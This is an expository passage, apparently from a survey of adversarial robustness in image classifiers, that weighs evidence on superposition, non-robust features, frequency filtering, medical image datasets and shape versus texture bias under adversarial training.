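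## Instability caused by how features are packed into a layer

A network can also be unstable because of how it stores its features, even if every feature is a sound basis for the decision. A layer often has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap, which is called superposition. An attacker can use the overlaps to make one feature look present by slightly changing many others.

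### Directions that overlap

Suppose a layer stores each feature i as a direction, which is a vector fᵢ of length 1 in the space of its activations. The representation h is then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength aᵢ of its feature in the input:

h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_k f_k

This is a hypothesis about trained networks, and it seems to hold for some features and fail for others. To read feature j, a later layer takes the dot product of h with f_j, written ⟨h, f_j⟩:

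⟨h, f_j⟩ = a_j + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ⟨fᵢ, f_j⟩

The term aᵢ⟨fᵢ, f_j⟩ is the interference of feature i with feature j. It is zero if the two directions are perpendicular, but a layer with n dimensions can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey (Shi, Li et al., 2026), gives a lower bound on the total overlap. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the bound implies a typical (root-mean-square) overlap of at least 0.2, however the features are arranged.

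Interference does little harm if most features are absent from most inputs. In Shi and colleagues' smallest example, a layer with one dimension stores two features, each either 0 or 1, as h = a₁ − a₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first and ReLU(−h) the second, and both are correct unless the two features occur together, in which case both outputs are 0. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of inputs, they occur together in one of every 10,000 inputs. A layer that stored only the first feature would miss the second in 1% of inputs, so its average squared error would be 50 times larger.

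### Many small pushes

Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, and the direction for "horse" has an overlap of +0.2 or −0.2 with each of the other 99. The next layer measures the activation along the "horse" direction, subtracts 0.5 and applies a ReLU. If the horse feature alone is active at strength 1, the result is 0.5. If a picture without a horse has two other features at strength 1, their interference is at most 0.4, so the result is correctly zero.

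An attacker then changes each of the other 99 features by 0.05, raising those with a positive overlap and lowering those with a negative one. Each change adds 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to the "horse" reading, for a total of 0.99. After the subtraction, 0.49 remains, almost the same as for a real horse, although the horse feature hasn't changed. If all the directions had been at right angles, the attack would have added nothing to the reading.

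The arithmetic resembles that of the linear horse classifier, but that classifier's weights could each reflect some evidence about horses. Here, a feature such as "wheel" counts towards "horse" only because the layer has fewer dimensions than features. The example assumes that a small change to the pixels can move all 99 features at once, which depends on the earlier layers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Gorton and Lewis, notes that the false activations enter the next layer, where they can cause further interference.

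### Toy networks with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large trained network, so researchers first tested the idea on toy networks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values through a narrow layer and reconstruct it:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction of one feature, so the weights show all the overlaps between features. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much this explains adversarial perturbations in practice.

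Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and tested for causation in both directions. They measured superposition as features per dimension, which is the sum of the squared entries of W divided by 20. The sum approximates the number of stored features because a stored feature's direction has length about 1 and a dropped feature's has length about 0. Their attack added a little noise and then took one gradient step, with an ℓ2 budget of a tenth of the average input's length.

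To test whether superposition affects stability, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity. The densest data had every feature in every input, and in the sparsest each feature was present a tenth of the time. Sparser data led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Varying sparsity is an imperfect way to control superposition, because it changes the inputs under attack as well as the network. Gorton and Lewis think this would hide the effect of superposition rather than create it, since an attack has fewer routes through the ReLUs when an input has fewer active features.

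To test the reverse direction, Gorton and Lewis adversarially trained networks at the same levels of sparsity. Vulnerability and features per dimension both fell. Matching sparsity keeps it from confounding the comparison, but the result can't show that the networks became more stable because they had less superposition. The networks were often more stable than their amount of superposition would predict, and Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the feature directions matters as well as their number.

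### A classifier with no shortcut to learn

The toy networks above reconstruct their input rather than classify it. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies a classifier instead. Its input contains several numbers as evidence for each class, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. The network is linear and passes the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Anyone can recompute the correct label after an attack to check whether the attack changed the true class or only the network's prediction.

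Stevinson and colleagues prove that the best ℓ2 attack from class A to class B changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to ⟨fᵢ, f_B − f_A⟩, where fᵢ is the direction for class i. In their trained networks, the direction that stored a class's evidence was about the same as the direction used to read its score. Suppose five classes share two dimensions, with their directions spaced evenly around a circle. The table shows the smallest change that makes the scores of A and B equal.

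| Class | Evidence before | Change | Evidence after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.07 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.30 | +0.11 | 0.41 | −0.40 | −0.13 |
| D | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| E | 0.30 | −0.11 | 0.19 | 0.15 | −0.13 |

The largest changes are to C and E, which have nothing to do with the choice between A and B. With a slightly stronger push, the network answers B, although A has about twice as much evidence as B and C also has more. If the layer had five dimensions and its directions were at right angles, each score would equal the evidence for its class. An attacker could then make the network answer B only by changing the evidence enough to make B the correct answer.

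In trained networks, Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts when the layer had as many dimensions as classes. With two dimensions and a perturbation budget of 0.1, robust accuracy fell from 100% for two classes to 56.3% for eight, while clean accuracy stayed above 99%.

They also compared the perturbations PGD found with the best ones according to the formula. The average cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97 for three sizes of network, compared with about 0 for random directions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gradient of a linear network points in the best direction whether or not its features overlap. The result for Square Attack is more informative because that attack uses no gradients. Its perturbations had a similarity of 0.55 on the largest network, which had 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

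All the evidence in this task is a core feature, because it determines the label by definition. The networks had no shortcut to learn, yet they failed under attack, so failing a stability test is not enough to show that a network relies on shortcuts. Counting evidence for C in favour of B is a mistake about features, but that evidence is not a shortcut to B, because it doesn't predict B in the training data.

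Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for instability but not necessary. The linear horse classifier shows that it isn't necessary, because a small perturbation changes the classifier's answer even though it has only one score and therefore no superposition.

### Image classifiers

To test the idea on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the final scores of a vision transformer and trained the whole network on CIFAR-10. For each successful attack, they calculated how much the perturbation changed each class's score and how much the overlaps between class directions predicted it would change. They left out the original and target classes, whose scores must change for the attack to work. An attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car", for example, also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse".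 The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Two other network designs showed the same trend.

The setup produces part of the high correlation. Each list of pushes is a set of dot products between the class directions and a single vector in the narrow layer. Because that layer has only two dimensions, any attack that moves the representation roughly towards the target will produce a list similar to the predicted one.

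Another of their results suggests that overlap between classes was not the main reason these networks failed. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, robust accuracy was 11.5% with a two-dimensional layer and 13.8% with a ten-dimensional one. Widening the layer reduced the overlap and changed the form of the attacks, but hardly made them less successful. Stevinson and colleagues instead contrast these figures with accuracy on blurred or noisy images, which rose from 50.2% to 77.2% with the wider layer, to argue that adversarial vulnerability isn't just a general weakness of networks with little capacity. Both readings are compatible with packing in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't change.

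A network may also pack its classes together without a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the final representation used fewer of its 384 dimensions. The number needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Features in earlier layers have no labels, so researchers have to estimate them. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. Each number represents a candidate feature. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks when the same number of candidate features were active. Gorton and Lewis take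 this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer that stores fewer features should be easier to reconstruct.

This evidence is indirect, because reconstruction error measures neither the number of features nor their overlap. For example, adversarial training might make the activations vary along fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct regardless of overlap. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation for the lower error, but Shi and colleagues point out that possible confounding factors remain untested. The experiment also tests only one direction of causation, because Gorton and Lewis had no way to change the superposition in a trained ResNet-18 and see whether the network's stability changed.

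PGD attacks also activated more candidate features. In the last stage of the network, an average of 126 were active for ordinary images and 351 for images attacked with PGD, but only 128 for images attacked with the fast gradient sign method. The increase under PGD would be expected if attacks work by interference. However, the autoencoder was trained on ordinary images, so it might also need more features to reconstruct unfamiliar activations.

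Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained a different result with another measure based on sparse autoencoders. They calculated each candidate feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and converted the shares into a number of effective features:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

F is 4 if four features have equal shares of the activation, and close to 1 if one feature has nearly all of it. Superposition is measured as F divided by the number of neurons. Adversarial training tended to raise F in wide networks with easy tasks and to lower it in narrow networks or with harder tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it reduced F by up to half in the early layers and raised it up to fourfold in the late ones.

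This contradicts the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. Bereska and colleagues see it as also contradicting the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability, but a network could store more features and still become more stable if it arranged them so that their overlaps were harder to exploit. F also depends on how well the autoencoder finds the real features, and Bereska and colleagues recommend it for comparisons rather than as a literal count. Shi and colleagues conclude from these studies that interference causes instability in controlled examples, but that its importance in ordinary deep networks is unresolved.

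### Transfer and relabelled images

The superposition account and the non-robust-feature account differ on when an attack on one network will fool another. If attacks alter fragile patterns in the data, they should transfer between networks that have learned the same patterns. If attacks exploit overlaps between features, transfer also requires the networks to have arranged their features in a similar way. Stevinson and colleagues prove that two of their linear networks have the same best attacks if the directions in one are a rotated copy of those in the other.

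In the evidence task, changing which classes tended to have evidence at the same time changed how often attacks transferred between networks. Features that often occur together interfere often, so training pushes their directions into arrangements where they interfere less. When all the evidence was independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours often occurred together, the networks all learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Within each condition, the networks learned the same task from the same kind of data, so the low transfer rate with independent evidence shows that shared features were not enough for attacks to transfer.

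The two accounts are harder to separate for image classifiers, because networks trained on the same photographs tend to share both their features and the way those features are arranged. The overlaps between CIFAR-10 classes were similar from one training run to the next. However, Stevinson and colleagues found that vision transformers first trained on ImageNet and then adapted to CIFAR-10 arranged the ten classes in a random order each time. Attacks that depend on these overlaps should transfer poorly between such networks, but attacks on shared fragile patterns should still transfer.

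The non-robust-feature account predicts the result of the relabelled-image experiments, in which a network trained only on attacked images learned to classify real ones. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition can explain this result too, since attacks contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", but they don't test this. The circle of five classes shows how the explanation might work. An attack from A to B changes the evidence for C and E most, but averaged over all four starting classes, attacks towards B raise the evidence for B more than for any other class. A new network could therefore learn something true about B from randomly chosen targets. With next-class targets, all attacks towards B start from A, so what the new network learns depends on which classes lie next to each other on the circle. The superposition account is therefore consistent with the success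 with next-class targets but doesn't predict it.

The accounts also differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues define a non-robust feature by the data and the perturbation budget, without reference to how a network stores it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on how it overlaps with the directions that decide the label.

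Both accounts can be partly right, and Elimadi (2026) tries to connect them in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack. Elimadi used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, but multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, so that the weak ones would be easy to erase. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity, while standard training kept all 100 at the two sparsest levels.

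The experiment's design made its clear result likely. At a sparsity of 0.9, the attack budget is about 0.9, more than four times the largest value a weak feature can have, so an attack could overwhelm any of them. The task was reconstruction, which has no labels, so "non-robust" here means only that a feature is weak. No one has yet tested whether adversarially trained image classifiers have less superposition because they drop predictive but fragile features.

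## Non-robust features on images nobody has attacked

Most networks in use are never attacked, so the effect of fragile features on ordinary images matters more in practice than their effect under attack. Ilyas and colleagues argued that these features help because they predict the label. They should also cause some errors, since a pattern that usually appears with one class will sometimes appear in an image of another. In the artificial problem with 900 weak features, the average of those features pointed to the wrong label about 0.1% of the time without any attack.

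In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "natural jammer" for a non-robust feature that misleads a network on an unaltered image. They claim that natural jammers are common in real photographs.

### Two networks and four groups of photographs

Two ResNet-50 networks, one with standard training and one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1, classified the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table shows how many images each network got right.

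| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network right | 33,071 (66.1%) | 5,002 (10.0%) |
| Standard network wrong | 2,140 (4.3%) | 9,787 (19.6%) |

The adversarially trained network should depend less on fragile features, so Zhang and colleagues interpret the 5,002 standard-only images as cases where these features helped the standard network, and the 2,140 robust-only images as cases where they caused its errors.

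To test this reading, they used frequency filtering. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad patches of light and colour, and high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges. A low-pass filter keeps only the waves within a distance r of the centre of the spectrum, where the lowest frequencies lie:

z_low(i, j) = z(i, j) if (i, j) is within r of the centre, and 0 otherwise

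Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) had used this filter on CIFAR-10 in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They showed eight test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from the high frequencies alone, which a person can barely see, but misclassified from the low frequencies, which look almost like the original. Fine detail can be informative on ImageNet too. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures stripped of their low frequencies in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, and accuracy reached 50%.

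When Zhang and colleagues filtered the standard-only images at r = 30, the standard network's accuracy on them fell from 100% to 23.7%. When they filtered the robust-only images at r = 50, its accuracy rose from 0% to 31.8%. They concluded that fine detail had produced the right answers in the first group and many of the wrong answers in the second. The cut-offs differ, so the sizes of the two changes aren't comparable.

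A second experiment combined the high frequencies of a robust-only image with the low frequencies of an image that both networks got right. If the fine detail were misleading by itself, the hybrid would often receive the first image's wrong label, but this happened in only 0.17% of random pairs. Zhang and colleagues infer that fine detail misleads only when it lines up with the rest of its own image.

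Cropping the images slightly also changed the answers. After a crop that removed 2% at the edges, 738 of the 2,140 robust-only images left the group and 873 others joined it. Larger crops, up to 8%, changed which images were in the group further, but its size stayed at about 2,300. Zhang and colleagues describe this as jamming that moves from image to image instead of disappearing.

### Would any two networks do the same?

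The standard network got every robust-only image wrong and every standard-only image right, so its accuracy starts at 0% on the first group, where edits cannot lower it, and at 100% on the second, where edits cannot raise it. Some movement in the reported directions would therefore occur even if non-robust features played no part. With 1,000 classes, the rise to 31.8% is too large to come from guessing alone, but it may only mean that the correct class was often a close second.

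The filter also caused far more errors than it corrected. At r = 50, accuracy on the images that both networks had classified correctly fell to 85.1%, which is about 4,900 new errors. The filter corrected only about 680 errors in the robust-only group.

Two standard networks also disagree on some images. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared two ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, with accuracies of 76.5% and 76.2%. Exactly one of the two was right on 8.5% of ImageNet images. Given their accuracies, the first alone was right on about 4.4% of images and the second alone on about 4.1%. The second was therefore right on about 17% of the images the first got wrong. The share was almost the same in the jammer study, where the adversarially trained network was right on 18% of the images the standard one got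 wrong.

A bigger difference in design increases disagreement even without adversarial training. By the same calculation, a vision transformer with standard training was right on about 6.4% of images that the first ResNet-50 got wrong.

A network's wrong answers are also less stable than its correct ones. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) retrained another version of ResNet-50 on ImageNet ten times. Two runs gave different answers on 5.9% of the images classified correctly and on 44.8% of those misclassified. Many of the changed answers were still wrong, but the figures suggest that misclassified images often lie close to a decision boundary, where a slight crop or blur could make the answer right or wrong. This could explain why similar numbers of images entered and left the robust-only group.

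Zhang and colleagues also give a working definition of a jammed image, which is one that the standard network gets wrong but would get right after some change that preserves its meaning, such as a crop. Most mistakes meet that definition. In *ImageNet-Hard* (2023), Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues tried different zooms and positions on each image. A ResNet-50 classified 75.75% of images correctly with the usual framing, and 94.46% when one success among 36 framings was enough. Reframing could therefore fix at least three quarters of its errors. Random guessing with 36 attempts would succeed on only 3.6% of images.

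The jammer study does contain controls, but they address other doubts:

- Taking an image apart into frequencies and putting it back together preserved the wrong answer in 99.9% of cases, so the transform itself doesn't cause the recovery.
- The recovery after cropping appeared with six methods of resizing, and also when a painted border replaced the crop, so it isn't an artefact of one resizing method.
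- With 17 different adversarially trained networks, the robust-only share stayed between 3.1% and 5.3%, so it doesn't depend on one training recipe.
- The robust-only groups of different architectures hardly overlapped. Their shared images were typically less than 15% of all the images in either group, which shows that being "jammed" isn't a property of the picture.

None of these controls replaces the adversarially trained network with a second standard one. It would be easy to run that experiment by filtering the images that only the second standard network gets right and counting how many the first then recovers. If the figure were near 31.8%, jammers would not be needed as an explanation.

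The grafting result has a similar gap. The host image kept its own low frequencies, which are usually enough for a network to classify it correctly, so the network might predict the host's label no matter what detail is added. To interpret the 0.17%, we would need to know how often an ordinary image's label transfers when its detail is grafted in the same way.

I think fragile features probably mislead networks on some clean images, because they don't always predict the right label. But the study doesn't show that they explain the 4.3%.

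### Fine detail is not the same as fragility

A low-pass filter can also miss non-robust features because they needn't lie in the high frequencies. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, measured which frequencies matter most in PGD attacks. For standard networks, these were mostly high on CIFAR-10 but low to middling on ImageNet, the dataset used in the jammer study. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that networks trained on Tiny ImageNet were much more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations than to high-frequency ones. A low-pass filter on ImageNet may therefore leave many non-robust features in place while blurring robust ones, such as sharp outlines.

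Maiya and colleagues also object that the test has no proper converse, because low frequencies are so closely tied to the label that blocking them harms classification whether or not they contain the network's fragile features.

Filtering is better suited to comparing how much two networks depend on fine detail. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) measured this on Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, using only images that each network had classified correctly. After a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, an adversarially trained network kept 71.1% of its correct answers and a standard one kept 15.8%. After a high-pass filter, which preserves fine detail and removes coarse structure, the adversarially trained network kept 3.6% and the standard one 16.5%.

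A cue can also be a frequency shortcut without being fragile. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for small sets of frequencies, about 5% of the spectrum, that were enough for a network to recognise a class. Most of these sets corresponded to textures. Networks did better on classes with such a shortcut than on other classes when tested on new or corrupted photographs, and on images attacked with the fast gradient sign method at 4/255. They did worse on the shortcut classes when tested on cartoons, paintings and other renditions.

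The last result is a reason not to assume that a small perturbation can erase a cue just because the cue fails on drawings. It doesn't show that the textures are stable, because that attack is weak and the shortcut classes were easier to begin with.

### Biomedical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested more directly how fragile features help and harm a network. They used five medical image datasets from the MedMNIST collection: PathMNIST (tissue slides), PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), OctMNIST (retinal scans), OrganSMNIST (CT slices of organs) and BreastMNIST (breast ultrasound). All images were 32 by 32 pixels, and every network had the same convolutional design.

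To isolate non-robust features, they repeated the relabelled-image experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with random target classes. They perturbed only the training images that the first network classified correctly, using 100 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255.

Networks trained only on the relabelled images did well above chance on unaltered test images from all five datasets. On the tissue slides, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) was 59.24%, where guessing gives 11%. On the chest X-rays it was 81.62%, where guessing gives 50%. Random targets allow some leakage of robust features, as Goh showed, so fragile features may not account for all of the accuracy on the tissue slides. The X-ray result is harder to explain by leakage. That dataset has only two classes, so if every attack changed the answer, every label was wrong, and a network that relied on the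 visible content would have scored below 50%.

For the opposite case, Mouton and colleagues adversarially trained networks at the same budget, using a loss that penalises any difference between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. AutoAttack reduced the standard networks' accuracy to almost zero on every dataset, while the adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74%.

They then tested all the networks on MedMNIST-C, which contains the same test images with changes such as blur, noise, compression and altered contrast. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent for two of the datasets.

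| Dataset | Training | Original images | MedMNIST-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Standard | 88.55 | 24.89 |
| PathMNIST | Adversarial | 76.08 | 45.78 |
| OctMNIST | Standard | 82.90 | 27.72 |
| OctMNIST | Adversarial | 72.60 | 60.90 |

The standard networks were more accurate on the original images in all five datasets, by 2 to 12 percentage points, but the adversarially trained networks were more accurate on the corrupted images in four of the five, by 8 to 33 points. The standard network's 27.72% on OctMNIST is hardly better than guessing among its four classes. Networks trained only on the relabelled images also fell to slightly above chance on four datasets, which is more direct evidence that the fragile features themselves fail under corruption.

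PneumoniaMNIST was the exception, since adversarial training brought no advantage on its corrupted images and the network trained only on relabelled images still performed well. Doubling the perturbation budget to 8/255 didn't change the pattern on the original images.

An average over corruptions can hide large differences between them. Yin and colleagues report that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made networks more accurate on images with noise and many kinds of blur, but less accurate on images with fog or changed contrast. Under the most severe contrast change, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%. The advantage on MedMNIST-C may therefore depend on which corruptions it includes.

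Mouton and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't train any network on corrupted images. Such training might narrow the gap. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) combined adversarial training with data augmentation on mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound images. The combination did better under distribution shift than six other methods, including adversarial training alone, and kept accuracy high on clean images.

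### When a fragile feature is a shortcut

Both studies support the claim that non-robust features are useful on data from the same source as the training images. In the jammer study, the standard network classified 2,862 more images correctly than the adversarially trained one. This lead of 5.7 percentage points is within the range for the medical datasets. Adversarial training changes more than which features a network uses, so non-robust features may not account for the whole lead. The evidence that relying on these features also hurts performance is strong only for the corruptions in the medical study, and only on four of its five datasets.

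A shortcut, as defined earlier, is a cue that fails under new conditions while the intended rule still works. The fragile features in OctMNIST nearly fit this definition, since the corrupted scans still held enough information for the adversarially trained network to reach 60.90%. But blur and noise can erase a faint sign of disease as easily as a trace left by the scanner, so the result doesn't show which of the two the standard network relied on. Mouton and colleagues say that testing on independently collected data still needs to be done.

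## Whether training for stability reduces reliance on shortcuts

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore whatever a small perturbation can change. If a shortcut is a faint pattern, such as the noise of one hospital's scanner, this training should make the network rely on it less. A small perturbation can't erase a background such as the pasture behind a cow, so there is no similar reason to expect less reliance on it. The experiments mostly fit this distinction. Adversarially trained networks depend less on texture than standard networks do, but many depend more on backgrounds.

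### Less texture, more shape

The evidence that stability training helps comes mainly from cue-conflict pictures, which give the shape of one object the texture of another. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared standard versions of three convolutional networks with versions adversarially trained on perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 3. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the standard networks chose the shape about 25% of the time and the adversarially trained ones about 67%.

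They also removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. Shuffling squares of a photograph removes its overall shape. Reducing the photograph to pure black and white or to a silhouette removes texture but keeps shape. The table shows percentages. Its last three columns cover only photographs that both versions of a network had classified correctly before the change.

| Network | Training | Shape chosen over texture | Correct when shuffled | Correct in black and white | Correct as silhouette |
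|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Standard | 26.4 | 34.6 | 20.1 | 7.7 |
| AlexNet | Adversarial | 65.3 | 16.9 | 35.3 | 9.3 |
| GoogLeNet | Standard | 25.1 | 49.7 | 43.5 | 10.2 |
| GoogLeNet | Adversarial | 65.6 | 31.2 | 44.6 | 24.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 22.2 | 58.0 | 17.0 | 4.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 70.4 | 34.5 | 53.9 | 22.3 |

All three designs changed in the same direction on every test, though some of the gains were tiny.

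Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, found the same shift with ℓ∞ training and in vision transformers. ResNet-50 named the shape in 17.4% of all cue-conflict pictures after standard training, 44.0% after ℓ2 training and 43.1% after ℓ∞ training. People named it in 77.6%. But the networks didn't become more reliable in general. ResNet-50's accuracy on pictures with altered contrast fell from 83.6% after standard training to 32.1% after ℓ2 training, and it also fell on rotated and noisy pictures.

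Gavrikov and colleagues explain the shift in terms of frequency. Texture consists largely of fine detail, which attacks can alter with small perturbations, so adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to it. The network must then classify by coarser structure, including the outlines of objects.

The gradients of adversarially trained networks also follow shapes more closely. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* maps how strongly each pixel affects the score, averaged over noisy copies of the image. The maps for adversarially trained networks are sparse and trace the contours of objects, while those for standard networks are noisier.

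Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and a less accurate network might use different cues for that reason alone. To control for this, the same paper includes a standard network whose training was stopped early, at a similar clean accuracy. On Caltech-256 photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, this network kept 9.8% of its correct answers and the fully trained standard network kept 16.8%. Nine adversarially trained networks kept between 19.8% and 22.5%, so lower accuracy doesn't explain their greater tolerance of changed textures.

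But stability and tolerance of changed textures didn't rise together. On Caltech-256, a network trained at a budget of 1/255 had a robust accuracy of only 1.7% at 8/255, compared with 31.2% for a network trained at 8/255, yet it kept more of its correct answers on repainted pictures (22.1% against 19.8%). On Tiny ImageNet, a network trained with the fast gradient sign method had almost no robust accuracy at 8/255 but kept 15.1% of its correct answers on repainted pictures, twice the standard network's share. Training on perturbed images can evidently reduce reliance on texture without making the network stable at 8/255.

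### A higher shape score without better recognition of shape

A network can choose shape more often because it recognises shapes better or because it recognises textures worse. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) separates the two using pairs of generated pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Local texture is the same in both, so a network can get both right only by using the arrangement. The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which the network gets both pictures right. With nine categories, guessing gives about 1%.

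Adversarially trained networks classified images by shape rather than texture more often as their training budget grew, but their configural shape scores hardly changed. This suggests that adversarial training weakens the use of texture without improving recognition of the whole shape. Compatible with this, Chen and colleagues found that after adversarial training, single neurons in their networks detected simpler features, such as colours and textures, and fewer detected objects.

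Shuffling a picture creates artificial edges, as Burgert and colleagues noted, and these may hurt the performance of a network that depends on strong edges. So although the drop on shuffled pictures seems to suggest that the network uses the arrangement, it may also occur in a network that ignores the arrangement.

Among the 86 models, large encoders trained without labels or with captions, such as DINOv2 and SigLIP, had the highest configural shape scores. A SigLIP model scored 77.8%, while a vision transformer of the same size and similar ImageNet accuracy, trained on labels, scored 23.6%. Models with high scores also tended to rely more on the object relative to the background. Yet DINOv2 encoders are extremely unstable under the attacks described earlier, so a model evidently doesn't need to be stable to recognize whole shapes well.

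Other training methods can also increase both stability and the preference for shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on images that began blurred, pale and low in contrast and gradually became clear, to imitate how a child's eyesight develops. The version with the strongest effect chose shape 90% of the time, compared with 34% for a network trained only on clear images. Networks trained this way also resisted adversarial attacks better, although their training included no attacks. Stability and a preference for shape may therefore often occur together because both result from relying less on fine detail.

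Their results also show why a high shape score isn't evidence that a network ignores backgrounds. They tested networks on scenes whose elements together form an abstract shape. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs has one of the highest shape scores on the usual test, but it recognised the abstract shape in only 14.3% of these pictures. Its representations grouped the pictures mainly by scene.

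### Why an attacker can make a shortcut worth using

The tests with added noise described earlier showed that adversarially trained ResNets were less sensitive to the object relative to the background. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) offer an explanation and test it on more networks. They start with a linear model that predicts a number y from features x with weights w. Some features are core and the others are shortcuts. Only the core features and some noise determine y, but the shortcuts are correlated with the core features.

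Without an attack, the prediction error is y − w·x. An attacker with budget ε in the ℓp norm can add at most ε‖w‖_q to its absolute size, where ‖w‖_q measures the weights in what mathematicians call the dual norm:

- For an ℓ1 attacker, it is the largest single weight.
- For an ℓ2 attacker, it is the Euclidean length of the weights.
- For an ℓ∞ attacker, it is the sum of their absolute values.

The features and the noise follow normal distributions, so the ordinary error does too. Let s be its standard deviation. Its average absolute size is then √(2/π) · s, or about 0.80s. Squaring the attacked error and averaging gives the theorem:

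adversarial loss = (1 − 2/π) s² + (√(2/π) · s + ε‖w‖_q)²

When ε = 0, this reduces to s², the ordinary squared error, and the best weights on the shortcuts are zero. When ε is larger, accepting a somewhat larger s can lower the loss if it makes ‖w‖_q smaller.

Suppose there is one core feature and three shortcuts that always equal it in the training data. A model with a weight of 1 on the core feature and a model with a weight of 1/4 on each of the four make exactly the same predictions, so s is the same for both. The attacker's effect on them differs:

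| Attacker's norm | Added error, weight of 1 on the core feature | Added error, weight of 1/4 on all four |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ε | ε/4 |
| ℓ2 | ε | ε/2 |
| ℓ∞ | ε | ε |

If s is 0.1 and ε is 0.5, spreading the weights lowers the ℓ2 adversarial loss from 0.34 to 0.11. An ℓ2 attacker has to divide a fixed length among four features, which makes the attack less effective. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full budget, so spreading the weights gives no protection.

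The spread-out model is more stable under perturbation but less accurate when the shortcuts stop agreeing with the core feature. If the core feature is 1 but the three shortcuts become −1, the model that uses only the core feature still predicts 1, while the spread-out model predicts 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2.

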